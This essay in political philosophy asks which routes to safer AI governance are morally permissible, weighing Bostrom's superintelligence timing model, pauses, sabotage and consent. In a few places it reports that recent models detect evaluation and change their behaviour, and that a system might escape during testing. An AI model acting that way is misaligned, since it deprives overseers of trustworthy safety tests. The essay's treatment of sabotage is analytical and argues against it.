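# Morally acceptable ways to move to safer AI governance

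## What makes a route to better institutions permissible

Proposals for governing advanced artificial intelligence (AI) mostly describe a goal, such as a licensing authority or a treaty. Which ways of reaching that goal are morally permissible is a separate question. It is a question for nonideal theory, the part of political philosophy about what to do when institutions are unjust or people do not comply with just rules.

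Suppose a country adopts a law that bars companies from training a more powerful AI model until independent inspectors have tested the last one. In one history, the legislature passes the law after two years of hearings, over the companies' objections. In another, a group bombs three data centres, killing forty people, and a frightened legislature passes the same law. Since the resulting regime is identical, whatever makes the second history worse must lie in the transition path, the sequence of actions by which a society moves from its present rules to better ones.

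That case is easy because a vote was available. It gets harder if the legislature refuses to act, or if other countries keep building AI regardless of what the legislature decides. People who expect a catastrophe may then say the peaceful route was never open, and ask what else they are permitted to do.

### What the dispute is about

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building their successors. Developers train these models rather than writing their behaviour line by line. In training, a program adjusts a very large set of numbers until the model's outputs score well, and the result can surprise the people who built it. Much of the argument about governance concerns a further stage, superintelligence, in which AI far exceeds human ability across nearly all important tasks. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe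 and Flynn (2018) assumed that this century would bring cheap machines that could replace almost all human labour, including research, and might quickly build better versions of themselves. They then worked out what would follow for policy.

A safer regime could include measures that differ in how much they demand. The mildest is compulsory testing, but recent models detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) points out. Full access to a model's internal numbers and training logs does not solve this problem. Pacing goes further by slowing the growth of capabilities without stopping development. A pause stops some or all frontier development for a time, and a ban is a legal prohibition with no built-in end.

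People disagree about the risk partly because they disagree about how soon superintelligence could arrive, whether methods for controlling AI will keep up with its abilities, and how far competition will push developers to cut corners. Bostrom and colleagues thought it plausible that the risk of destruction, including human extinction, would not be very small. They also thought success could bring medicine so good that ageing no longer limits human life, perhaps soon after superintelligence arrives, which would make speed a matter of life and death for people alive now. Two people with the same moral principles can therefore disagree about a ban if one puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a hundred and the other at one in two. Others accept that the risk is high but distrust the governments that would enforce a ban.

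A theory of permissible routes therefore can't assume that people agree about the risk. Those who have to live with a measure will estimate the risk differently, so some may see it as reasonable emergency action and others as an outrage.

### Rawls's three conditions

The philosopher John Rawls, whose work shaped most of this debate, divided the theory of justice into two parts. Ideal theory works out the principles of a just society, assuming that people generally comply with them, while nonideal theory starts from the unjust present. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), his book on relations between societies, Rawls set three conditions for nonideal theory. As *Justice in Theory and Practice* (Laurence, 2023) restates them, a way forward must be morally permissible, politically possible, and likely to be effective in leading towards justice.

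A policy has to be effective, permissible and feasible. Bombing data centres might work, but it would be murder. A worldwide moratorium that every government freely accepted would wrong hardly anyone, though perhaps no coalition can bring it about. Company pledges are permissible and clearly feasible, but they may change nothing.

*The Law of Peoples* sets out what states may permissibly do to one another. Rawls lists a few urgent human rights, among them freedom from slavery and the security of ethnic groups from mass murder. He holds that war is justified only in self-defence or, in grave cases, to protect those rights. A society that honours them should not face forceful intervention, which for Rawls includes economic sanctions as well as military action. Read literally, this protects a state that treats its own citizens decently while it builds superintelligence, however reckless the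 project, unless the project itself counts as aggression against everybody else. Rawls was not writing about a danger of that kind, and much of the later argument about force depends on whether such a project counts as aggression.

In *Ideal and Nonideal Theory*, Simmons (2010) interprets nonideal theory as a theory of transition. On this view, a policy should be judged as part of a longer course that ends in a just society, not by its immediate results alone. Similarly, a climber who wants to reach the highest mountain has to know where it is, because the nearest higher ground may lie in the wrong direction. A weak AI testing law could make things slightly safer this year and still be a bad step if it persuaded the public that nothing more was needed.

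The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued that reformers do not need a picture of the ideal society to reduce injustice. They only need to rank the options in front of them, just as someone can compare the heights of two mountains without knowing which mountain is the tallest. AI policy gives this view some support. People who want a safer regime disagree about the ideal, since some want superintelligence built carefully and others want it never built, but both groups can agree that a given testing law is better than none.

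But a ranking of options does not show whether any of them is severely unjust. Laurence thinks the most damaging objection to Sen comes from the philosopher David Estlund, who argues that "Slavery is profoundly unjust" measures slavery against a threshold rather than comparing it with other options. People need judgments of that kind to decide what they may do in response, since severe injustice can license forms of resistance that would otherwise be wrong. Opponents of present AI development have the ordinary means of politics if it is merely worse than some alternative, but they may have more than that if it is a grave wrong against everyone it endangers. A ranking of policies cannot show which of these is the case.

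### Whether a wrongful route puts a goal out of reach

Allen Buchanan, a philosopher who writes on international law and secession, requires a good theory to set an ideal that people can reach by morally acceptable means. *Feasibility Constraints for Political Theories* (Lawford-Smith 2010) quotes the conditions from his 2004 book. An ideal is feasible if people could put its principles into effect, given human psychology and capacities, the laws of nature and the resources available. It is accessible if people can get from present conditions to something close to it by a "practicable route". It is morally accessible if the transition does not involve "unacceptable moral costs".

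A worldwide ban on superintelligence, for example, is feasible in Buchanan's sense because human beings can live without superintelligence, as they always have. It is accessible if some sequence of laws, agreements or threats leads to it from a world of competing states. If the only such sequence includes a war between nuclear powers, the ban is accessible but not morally accessible.

The Finnish philosopher Juha Räikkä argued in 1998 that a goal's feasibility depends partly on the moral harm that is unavoidable in reaching it. On that view, a goal is not feasible if people can reach it only by causing too much moral harm, and a theory that recommends such a goal fails by its own standards.

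Lawford-Smith resists a moral condition of this kind, and Southwood, in *The feasibility issue*, explains what is wrong with treating cost as part of feasibility. Whether something can happen and whether it would cost too much seem to be different questions, and they play different roles in deliberation. We can drop an infeasible option, but we may have to keep considering a terribly costly one because the alternatives could cost even more. Southwood also cites work with Matthew Lindauer on how people use the word. People hesitate to call a very costly proposal feasible, but the hesitation can disappear once somebody states the costs openly. This suggests they were using "infeasible" as a polite way of saying "not worth it".

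The objection is sound, and it matters for AI, because somebody who dismisses sabotage as unrealistic may be making a moral judgment without defending it. Räikkä's practical point still holds. Sen distinguishes a culmination outcome, the state of affairs at the end, from a comprehensive outcome, which includes the process that led there. A ban after patient negotiation and a ban after a nuclear exchange have the same culmination outcome but very different comprehensive outcomes. People always choose between comprehensive outcomes, so what it takes to reach a goal can make it not worth pursuing now, even though the end state would be good.

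Buchanan's middle condition, accessibility, also raises a difficulty, because a route has to be open to somebody. On one leading account, which Southwood helped to develop, an outcome is feasible for an agent if the agent would be reasonably likely to succeed if it tried. An agent that is merely unwilling to try therefore can't claim that the outcome is infeasible. Southwood's example is the Australian government, which could process refugees onshore but is strongly disposed not to. The same reasoning applies to an AI company that could slow down tomorrow but does not want to.

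Feasibility is harder to establish for groups than for single agents. Each of ten states may be able to stop its own programme, but it may still be doubtful that the ten can act together, since each needs assurance that the others will stop too. The claim that "humanity should pause" doesn't specify any agent who could try to do so.

Early success is also weaker evidence of feasibility than it appears. Lawford-Smith criticises the philosopher Gillian Brock for inferring that global taxes are feasible from the fact that 38 governments had adopted a levy on air tickets. The same features that make the first steps easy may make the goal unreachable. Bill Gates made a similar point about climate: small improvements in efficiency could cut emissions by 30 per cent without bringing the world any nearer to an 80 per cent cut, which needs new inventions. Companies may sign safety pledges because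 the pledges require little of them. If so, a long list of signatures is not evidence that they would accept limits that make them lose their lead.

### Judging a policy by its direction

Bostrom and colleagues, who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, tried another way to proceed without defending or assuming an ideal. They asked how the special circumstances of a transition to superintelligence should change a person's priorities, whatever those priorities were to begin with.

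Suppose somebody gives economic equality the weight *X* under present conditions, and let *Y* stand for the special circumstances. The method is to find a function *f* such that the right weight under *Y* is *f*<sub>Y</sub>(*X*). In the simplest case the function adds a fixed amount, so egalitarians and libertarians should both care somewhat more about equality but would remain far apart. The three call the result a vector field, after the diagrams in which an arrow at each point shows a direction of movement. The method is useful only where the arrows point in similar directions. They concede that if every ideology needed its own function, the method would be reduced to a lookup table.

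One place where they do is risk imposed on outsiders. A little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would bear her share of the danger from superintelligence, so anyone who gives fairness any weight has reason to want her to share in the benefits if things go well. From this the three draw a Risk Compensation Principle: policymakers should consider arranging payment for the people whom a risky activity endangers, especially where the victims would be dead and so could not be paid afterward. They also warn that a rule that charges innovators for the risks they create but ignores the benefits they spread could suppress experiments that everyone has reason to want.

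Other considerations also affect the choice of route. Because events may move fast, it becomes more valuable for governments to be able to decide quickly or, failing that, for somebody to be able to slow the technology to the pace of ordinary politics. Because change may reshuffle wealth and power, people who dislike risk should put more weight on continuity. And if the world would otherwise fail to coordinate and suffer a catastrophe, there should be some way to stabilise it in time, even through intensive global surveillance or a single worldwide decision-maker.

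Special circumstances might give state A more reason than usual to harm state B, and B more reason to harm A. The general lesson would be that everyone should attack each other more, which nobody wants, so the paper leaves out recommendations that fail to generalise in this way (as a footnote explains). A state tempted to bomb a rival's data centres could apply the same test by asking whether it would accept its rival following the same rule.

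The method is an incomplete guide to permissible means because it uses weights, and a moral prohibition does not behave like a weight. Someone who thinks that killing bystanders is ruled out does not assign it a disvalue of, say, 70, which an emergency might lower to 50. The arrows also conflict. Continuity and drastic stabilisation pull in opposite directions just when the choice is most pressing, and the paper contains no rule for deciding between them, though it was not meant to supply one.

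### Coercion, legitimacy and transition cost

To coerce people is to make them comply by force or by the threat of a penalty. Every law relies on coercion, so coercion alone cannot disqualify a route. It matters who coerces whom, and by what right. A company that slows its own work coerces nobody, though its customers may wait longer for a product and its staff may lose their bonuses. An inspector with the power to shut a laboratory coerces its owners, and a foreign air force coerces people who had no vote in the matter.

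Legitimacy is the moral right of an institution to make and enforce rules. Buchanan's *Political Legitimacy and Democracy* defines it as being morally justified in wielding political power, a definition that does not automatically exclude even a military occupation. On this approach, legitimacy has to be argued for case by case, and a national flag or an election is evidence for it, perhaps strong evidence. Rost sets a more demanding standard, requiring those who govern to be able to justify their decisions with reasons that the people bound by those decisions can follow and could reasonably accept. An agency that closes laboratories on secret evidence could meet Buchanan's standard but would struggle to meet Rost's.

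Rost adds the philosopher Philip Pettit's condition of non-domination, under which nobody should hold an uncontrolled power to interfere arbitrarily in other people's lives, and those affected by a decision must have a practical way to challenge it. Rost rated six existing arrangements, from the software that American courts use in sentencing to the voluntary commitments of frontier AI companies, against these conditions and four others. The arrangements showed strain more consistently on legitimacy and non-domination than on the capacity to correct a system or to withstand a shock. Rost was the only rater, and says that the sample cannot separate the effect of more capable AI from the effect of weaker institutions. Still, the result should worry all reformers, because a regime that stops dangerous AI may leave fewer people holding unchecked power over everybody, which is the same kind of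 power that people feared AI would have.

Consent seems able to make a route permissible, since many things that would be wrong to impose on people are unobjectionable once they agree. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that consent will continue to have this effect. They imagine a system so skilled in argument that it could persuade almost anyone to accept almost any deal, and suggest that a person's agreement might then count only if they had a qualified AI adviser on their side.

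A transition cost is a loss that the change itself causes. Investors lose the value of a half-built data centre, engineers lose their jobs, and in a violent transition people lose their safety or their lives. An opportunity cost is a benefit that people forgo because AI arrives later or never, such as a cure that comes ten years too late. The distinction matters because the losses fall on different people. An investor in a ruined project can calculate the loss and seek compensation, but neither the patients themselves nor a compensation fund can tell whom an earlier cure would have saved.

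### Six questions for every case

From these materials come six questions that any proposed route has to answer.

1. **Does it work?** This joins Rawls's third condition to Buchanan's accessibility. Somebody in particular must have a fair chance of bringing the regime about, and the regime must last once it exists.
2. **Is it necessary?** A route is necessary if no less harmful means would achieve the aim. The condition comes from the ethics of self-defence and from just war theory, the body of thought on when and how states may fight.
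3. **Is it proportionate?** The harm must not be excessive in relation to the good achieved. This has the same origin, and courts use a version of it when a law restricts a right.
4. **Who has the authority?** Theories of legitimacy supply this one. A parliament, a company board and a lone saboteur may do the same thing with very different standing.
5. **Who bears the costs?** The source is the theory of distributive justice, together with the argument of Bostrom and colleagues about risks that fall on people who never agreed to them.
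6. **Can it be undone?** This follows from uncertainty about the risk, and from Simmons's insistence on looking at later steps as well as the next one. It is also close to Rost's requirement that somebody be able to correct a system after a mistake.

Consequentialists and rights theorists can both use this list, though they will not always get the same answers. Consequentialists judge actions by their results alone, while rights theorists hold that people have claims which good results do not simply override.

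Consequentialists and rights theorists disagree most when an act has a small chance of preventing an enormous harm. Suppose an act of sabotage would certainly kill ten people and would lower the chance of human extinction by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, it would save 8,000 lives in expectation, or 800 for each person killed, so a simple consequentialist would favour it. A rights theorist would object that the ten have done nothing to lose their claim not to be killed, and that a tiny chance of saving others does not cancel that claim.

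Consequentialists have a good reason for caution too. Sabotage could provoke retaliation, discredit peaceful campaigners or drive development into secret military sites. If these effects raise the chance of extinction by two in a million, the expected harm outweighs the expected benefit. Nobody can estimate such figures to the nearest millionth, so the result depends on what the person doing the calculation already believed.

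Necessity is hardly a separate test for a consequentialist, since the best option is the one with no better alternative. For a rights theorist it is a separate test, because a person who harms others owes them an explanation of why no gentler option would have worked, even if the harm led to a better outcome. On proportionality, the consequentialist counts everyone's losses alike, while the rights theorist asks who suffers them. An executive who knowingly imposes a grave risk on the public may have weakened their own claim against interference, but the night cleaner in the same building has not.

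Consequentialists and rights theorists disagree less about authority than one might expect. In *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy*, Goodin argues that the impersonal calculation that makes utilitarianism unattractive as a personal creed suits it to the work of public officials. A consequentialist who accepts this can let governments weigh lives against lives and still want private citizens to follow firm rules, because private citizens answer to no one for their errors. A rights theorist reaches a similar conclusion because nobody gave a private saboteur the authority to act. The two differ when a legitimate government does something harmful but useful, such as expropriating a company without compensation. The consequentialist then looks at incentives and public support, while the rights theorist thinks the owners may be owed something whatever the incentives are.

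Consequentialists and rights theorists both care about whether a step can be reversed. For consequentialists, a reversible step keeps options open while evidence comes in, which favours a pause over a war. Reversibility does not always favour restraint, because releasing a dangerous system might be the least reversible act of all. Rights theorists add that an emergency power without an end date leaves people at the holder's mercy, even if the holder never abuses it.

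Few rights theorists think rights are absolute, and many accept that a right can be overridden to prevent a large enough catastrophe. Human extinction is among the largest catastrophes possible, so disagreement with these theorists over AI is mostly about how likely extinction is, whether the proposed act would prevent it, and whether the people proposing the act are entitled to judge these things for everyone else.

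## What delay costs: Bostrom's 2026 model of when to build superintelligence

Any measure that slows AI means that some people who would have lived to see its benefits will die first. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom tried to quantify this loss. He found that even a high risk of extinction was often worth taking, which surprised many people because he had done much to make human extinction a serious academic subject.

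About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and ageing. Bostrom supposes that a superintelligence with the right goals could prevent most of these deaths, in which case humanity has no safe option. He compares AI development to heart surgery, where the patient may die on the operating table but will certainly die without it, rather than to Russian roulette, as critics often do.

Bostrom's calculations use a person-affecting view, in which choices are judged by how they affect people who exist or will exist anyway. An impersonal view also counts the good of possible future people, and under it extinction is worse than the deaths it involves. Bostrom left the impersonal view for later work, and much of the criticism of the paper is about that decision.

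### Launching now or never

In the simplest model, people alive today have 40 years left on average. After a successful launch, medicine holds everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent. At that rate people live about 1,400 more years on average. The launch also has a probability *x* of killing everybody at once, so it raises life expectancy if

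(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which means *x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 0.97.

In other words, launching lengthens the average life as long as the risk of universal death is below about 97 per cent.

The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the threshold would fall to about 33 per cent (1 − 40/60). It would rise to 67 per cent if those 60 years were twice as good as life now. Somebody who doubts that ageing has a cure should therefore use a much lower threshold than the one based on 1,400 years, though one in three is still a very high risk.

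The comparison is also between launching today and never launching. Most people who want to slow AI down want it to arrive later and be safer, so the more useful question is how long to wait.

### When another year of waiting pays

For this Bostrom needs three quantities. Before launch, people die at a yearly rate *m*<sub>0</sub> of 1/40, or 2.5 per cent. After a successful launch they die at a rate *m*<sub>1</sub> of 1/1,400. The probability *P* that a launch kills everyone falls over time as safety research advances. If the launch comes after *t* years, the average person can expect to live

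*E*(*t*) = (1 − e<sup>−*m*<sub>0</sub>*t*</sup>)/*m*<sub>0</sub> + e<sup>−*m*<sub>0</sub>*t*</sup>(1 − *P*)/*m*<sub>1</sub>

more years. The first term counts the years people live before the launch. The second multiplies the share of people still alive at the launch by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow. Differentiating shows that a little more waiting raises *E* as long as

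yearly fall in *P* > *m*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *P*) − *m*<sub>1</sub>.

The right-hand side is the loss from waiting a year. In that year 2.5 per cent of people die, and each of them loses a 1 − *P* chance of a very long life. The small term *m*<sub>1</sub> is subtracted because everyone else lives through that year. When *P* is 20 per cent, the loss is 0.025 × 0.8 − 0.0007, or about 0.019, so waiting is worthwhile only if research cuts the risk by more than about 1.9 percentage points a year.

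The best delay in this model depends on how high the risk starts and how fast research reduces it:

| Yearly cut in the remaining risk | Risk starts at 5% | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% | Risk starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
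| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Suppose the risk starts at 20 per cent and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. At first the risk falls by about two percentage points a year, which only just makes up for the harm of waiting, so the best delay is eight months. An early launch is favoured when progress is very slow, because waiting reduces the risk so little, and also when it is very fast, because the work is soon done.

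The model greatly overstates how much short delays harm people now alive, because its 2.5 per cent annual death rate is more than three times the actual rate. The paper does not make this comparison, but 170,000 deaths a day come to about 62 million a year, which is under 0.8 per cent of eight billion people. The model's rate is higher because it spreads deaths evenly over time, while most people now alive are fairly young and will die decades from now. With the actual rate, the loss from a year's delay at 20 per cent risk falls from 1.9 points to about 0.55. The best delay in the example grows from eight months to around eleven years, or somewhat less once one allows for today's population dying faster as it ages.

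### Discounting and risk aversion

Later versions of the model give less weight to years of life further in the future. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, the 1,400 years are worth about 33 years of present life, and the ordinary 40 are worth about 18. With these values, the threshold in the go/no-go test falls from 97 per cent to about 44 per cent, or to about 72 per cent if life after the launch is twice as good. Discounting also limits how much an enormous lifespan can add. In the online comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, several people called the 1,400-year figure arbitrary, and Bostrom replied that in the fuller models even a lifespan of a billion years would not make an immediate launch best in every ordinary case.

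Most people would also refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them on the spot. Bostrom represents this risk aversion by making each extra year worth a little less than the one before, using a degree of aversion taken from health economics. When the model also includes discounting and a doubled quality of life, and research removes a tenth of the risk each year, the best delay is 1.1 years from a starting risk of 20 per cent and 8.4 years from 50 per cent. In both cases, the chance of killing everyone is still about one in five at launch. The model selects the point after which waiting would do living people more harm than good, and launching then can still be very dangerous.

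### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Safety research may speed up once a superintelligent system exists, because researchers can then study the system itself, rather than only its weaker predecessors, and even use it to help with the work. Bostrom therefore assumes a burst of progress just after the system becomes available, followed by diminishing returns.

In one scenario the system is five years away, and research removes 5 per cent of the remaining risk each year until then. Once the system arrives, research removes risk at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about four months, then 25 per cent a year for the following year. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, the best pause after arrival lasts 1.3 years. If developers could also speed up the first stage, the best plan would be to build the system immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch it 3.7 years before it would otherwise have arrived.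 Bostrom's summary of the advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", means building the system quickly and then pausing before launch.

This advice depends on the burst, and the rates are assumed, not measured. The model also treats a finished system as harmless until somebody launches it. If the system could escape during testing, or if a spy could steal it, building it quickly would bring the danger forward. A developer can also pause only if rivals are not about to overtake it, and Bostrom estimates that the current leader is a few months ahead.

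Another version of the model adds safety tests. The decision-maker does not know the starting risk, which could be anything from 1 to 99 per cent, and a system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. The best plan is then a rule for responding to test results rather than a fixed launch date. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average delay from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 per cent. In another, testing brings the launch forward by two years at slightly higher risk. The benefit disappears if decision-makers ignore the results. It would also shrink if dangerous systems behaved well during tests, which is a real worry because, as Rost points out, recent models detect when they are being evaluated.

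The case for building superintelligence quickly is much weaker if something else lowers the death rate. Bostrom imagines that everyone became confident of a 90 per cent drop in age-related decline within five years. Waiting 50 years for superintelligence would then lead to no more deaths than waiting less than ten years does now. One participant in the online discussion objected that Bostrom models eight scenarios for the pace of safety research but never estimates how likely such a medical breakthrough is. The objection matters for the test of necessity because, if ordinary biology helped by narrower AI could provide most of the extra years of life, nobody could defend gambling with everyone's life as the only way to get them.

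Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Medical AI isn't the bottleneck to medical progress*, doubt that this would work. On the blog of their company, Mechanize, they argue that the main obstacle to new medicine is that the world economy is too small to support it, and that AI aimed only at biology would not change this. In the online discussion, Bostrom was more hopeful about longevity medicine but noted that progress so far had been slow.

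### Who gains most from speed

People have different interests in when superintelligence is launched. A healthy 20-year-old can wait 15 years for a safer launch, but a 75-year-old with cancer probably would not live that long. People who are poor or miserable also have less to lose from a risky early launch and more to gain.

Many philosophers accept prioritarianism, the view that a benefit counts for more when it goes to someone who is badly off. Bostrom argues that this view favours an earlier launch than weighting everyone's benefits equally would. Poor countries have younger populations, but their people still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, so an earlier launch tends to be more urgent for the poor.

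Some would object that a person who has reached about seventy has had a full life, and that the young deserve priority because they haven't. This view would favour longer delays. Bostrom replies that old age seems dispensable because it now brings illness and loneliness, which the new medicine would remove. Old people value their time even under present conditions. When researchers asked hospital patients over 80 how much of a remaining year of life they would trade for excellent health, more than two-thirds said they would give up at most one month.

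The prioritarian argument works only if the treatment reaches the worst off. In the model everyone lives longer, and the paper leaves aside most other questions of distribution. A participant in the discussion asked what would happen if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires received the treatment. Average life expectancy would then rise by about four and a half hours, and the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97 per cent to roughly one in 75,000. A government that justifies speed by appealing to the sick and the poor therefore owes them some guarantee of access.

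### How a pause can do harm

Bostrom also lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or the campaign for one, could backfire. A pause may fail to reduce the risk. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse a later pause when they need one. Lawmakers may write rules that burden useful products with paperwork without reducing the danger.

Development could also move underground, or to less scrupulous companies or less cooperative states. An exemption for national security would push it into the military, where there would be less democratic oversight and a greater danger of an AI-assisted coup. Signatories of a treaty might cheat, or come into conflict over accusations of cheating. Talk of a pause could itself persuade governments that AI is worth racing for.

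Other harms come from the politics of delay. If campaigners warn of catastrophe and none arrives, people may stop listening to them. Some supporters may become radical or violent. AI companies may unite in their own defense and sideline safety researchers.

Even a pause that held would have drawbacks. It could bring a recession and make people see politics as a fight over fixed resources. It would prolong the world's exposure to dangers that better AI might reduce, and the system used to enforce it could become a tool of tyranny. Chips and algorithms might keep improving, so lifting the pause could cause a sudden, riskier jump in capabilities. The pause might also become permanent.

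Critics in the online discussion replied that several of these items describe a pause that fails, which is no argument against one that works, and that the international race has already begun. Both replies are fair, but neither refutes the list, because anyone who proposes a pause has to say how likely it is to fail and how bad failure would be. Bostrom gives no probabilities, and he concedes that a failed campaign could do some good by raising money for safety work.

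Most of these harms arise from the transition, so they vary with the route. Bostrom is least worried about a leading developer using its lead to take precautions, since this needs no enforcement and the pause ends when a rival catches up. A government moratorium carries more risk of militarisation and indefinite delay. A strict worldwide prohibition might prevent secret military programmes better than a national one, but it is the most likely to become permanent.

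Bostrom ends the paper by stating that the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". But Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, summarised it under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it". Jack Clark co-founded the AI company Anthropic, so he is one of the people whose decisions the paper might affect.

### Counting people who do not exist yet

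Bostrom (2003) reached a very different conclusion in *Astronomical Waste*, an essay about what is lost by settling space later than we could. He argued that a utilitarian who wants as many good lives as possible should accept a delay of over ten million years to cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. The local supercluster has about 10<sup>13</sup> stars, and if each could support ten billion people, every second of delay forgoes more than ten trillion possible lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, and one per cent of even one billion years is ten million years, so the lower risk saves more possible lives than the delay loses.

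The two works are consistent. In the 2003 essay, Bostrom noted that a person-affecting utilitarian would have to put more emphasis on speed, because existing people must survive long enough to enjoy the results. The 2026 paper develops that point in detail.

Under the marginal rule, the best time to launch depends heavily on the choice of view. On the impersonal view, the main danger in waiting is that something else destroys humanity first. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, considers a case in which the launch risk falls by a tenth each year and humanity has a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of extinction from other causes. Replacing the 2.5 per cent death rate in the rule with that 0.1 per cent means launching only when the risk has fallen to about 1 per cent, which takes about 29 years from a starting risk of 20 per cent. In Bostrom's basic model, launch comes at about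 19 per cent, after eight months. Binder adds that people who care mainly about their own survival will accept more risk than is best for humanity, which is a reason to worry about who makes the decision.

If people alive today would make even a small sacrifice for future generations, the model supports a much longer delay. A participant in the discussion rebuilt the basic model and assumed that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for this purpose. In the 20 per cent example, the delay then grows from eight months to eleven years. Life expectancy drops from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch falls from about 19 per cent to 6 per cent.

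Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued there that the person-affecting view is no basis for public decisions, because any earlier generation that followed it would have risked humanity's future for the slightest chance of immortality. Bostrom answered that governments in practice spend far more on present citizens than on distant generations, and that the view might be one of several considerations in a sensible morality. Another participant cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way. This shows that concern for the far future is weaker than Habryka supposes, but even weak concern is enough to produce the eleven-year delay.

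### Whether a pause would ever end

On the impersonal view, a pause of a few decades would lose very little value, but a permanent pause could be far worse. *Astronomical Waste* defines an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. If humanity needs superintelligence to fulfil its potential, a permanent ban fits the second part of that definition.

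Bostrom describes two ways people could keep putting off the launch without deciding to abandon it. In the first, they act like a swimmer at the edge of a cold lake who fully intends to go in, but not this minute, and feels the same a minute later. The second needs no weakness of will. If the people in charge are always healthy and middle-aged, they always stand to gain from waiting a few more decades, and when the date arrives, a new group with the same interest has replaced them. Competition would probably prevent such delay, so it is most worrying where a single power or an international body controls the timing.

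As long as research keeps reducing the risk, the model's recommended delay shrinks by one year each year, so the launch date stays the same. Somebody in the online discussion mistakenly suspected that the recommendation would always be "three more years" and that the launch date would therefore never arrive.

The danger that a pause never ends has to be weighed against the risk of not pausing. Suppose a pause would lower the risk of extinction by five percentage points but has a 2 per cent chance of becoming permanent. Even if a permanent pause were as bad as extinction, pausing would be worth it unless the chance of permanence rose above 5 per cent. A permanent pause is probably less bad than extinction, since people living under a ban can change their minds. The danger of permanence is therefore a reason to settle in advance how a pause ends, which is a problem for the proposed treaty,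 rather than a reason never to begin one.

### Killing 97 per cent to save three

According to a footnote in the paper, the risk figure could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. One critic based an objection on this, using a hypothetical offer to kill 97 per cent of people for certain and give the rest 1,400 years each. In the go/no-go model, this has exactly the same value as a 97 per cent chance that everybody dies, yet nearly everyone would find the offer monstrous. For anyone who cares at all about the future, the offer is even better than the gamble, because the survivors could have descendants.

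Bostrom replied that the simple model was meant to show only that building superintelligence would raise life expectancy at any risk up to 97 per cent, not that such a risk is acceptable. The later models partly account for what it leaves out. Bostrom also suggested that killing people may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even if the expected results are the same, and that a lottery with a few winners would leave extreme inequality.

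The critic pointed out that the later models have the same problem with smaller numbers. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and research removes a twentieth of it each year, the launch in the basic timing model comes when the risk is still 32 per cent. In expected years of life, launching then is equivalent to killing 32 per cent of people for the benefit of the rest.

The distinction between killing and letting die is defensible, but it excuses governments more than developers. A government that declines to ban superintelligence arguably only allows a risk, whereas a company that switches the system on imposes that risk on other people. Rights theorists can therefore accept all of Bostrom's arithmetic and still deny that it makes launching permissible for any developer.

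### Consent

The surgery comparison is weakest here, because a heart patient decides for themselves and risks only their own life. Jan Kulveit, another critic in the discussion, wrote that the paper in effect lets a utilitarian planner decide on the operation and omits much of what people want, such as happy lives for their children and a world that goes on.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström makes the fullest version of this complaint in *Full speed ahead!*. He guesses that if you asked ordinary people what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept in exchange for living to 1,000, most would not accept even 1 per cent. Going ahead on the grounds that they misunderstand their own interests would, he argues, be extreme paternalism. Häggström concedes that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, so he asks instead for informed consent from a solid majority of the world's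 population.

Häggström also accuses Bostrom of arguing for speed and then disclaiming any recommendation, so that he can retreat whenever someone objects. The accusation is partly fair. The paper's title does state the restriction to existing people, and philosophers often work out the implications of views they do not hold. But the paper states some claims, such as the one about surgery, unconditionally, and its closing slogan sounds like advice.

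Bostrom replied to Kulveit on consent that one can analyse the consequences of a choice without saying who should make it. That is a good defence of the paper, but it also limits how the paper can be used. Even if the paper's analysis is right, anyone acting on it would still need consent, just as a surgeon who is right about the odds still has to ask the patient.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban, make a related point in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). As far as they know, nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want to endanger their families for the chance of a cure. They recommend that people who want to escape death sign up for brain preservation. Bostrom thinks there is a fair chance that present methods work, but observes that hardly anybody uses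 them.

Like a launch, a pause is imposed on people who haven't agreed to it, including the sick. But a pause leaves a dying patient with an illness they already had, while a launch exposes a healthy child to a new danger. The question of whether people have a right not to be exposed to such a danger comes up again with the proposed American ban.

### Barnett's case for speed

In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Matthew Barnett (2026) defends accelerating AI without relying on a timing model. He expects faster AI to bring better medicine, much greater prosperity and more varied products to billions of living people. He observes that hardly anyone asks about effects over the next billion years in debates about housing or medicine. People usually answer that AI is special because it could cause extinction, and Barnett traces the great weight they give that risk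 to *Astronomical Waste*.

The forum essay *AI Risks Are Not Fundamentally Unique* offers another argument against treating AI as a special case. If AI comes to drive nearly all economic growth, pausing it would be like pausing electricity in 1880, which would have held back most other technologies too. The comparison illustrates how much a pause could forgo, but it leaves out the risk, since nobody in 1880 had reason to think that electricity might kill everyone.

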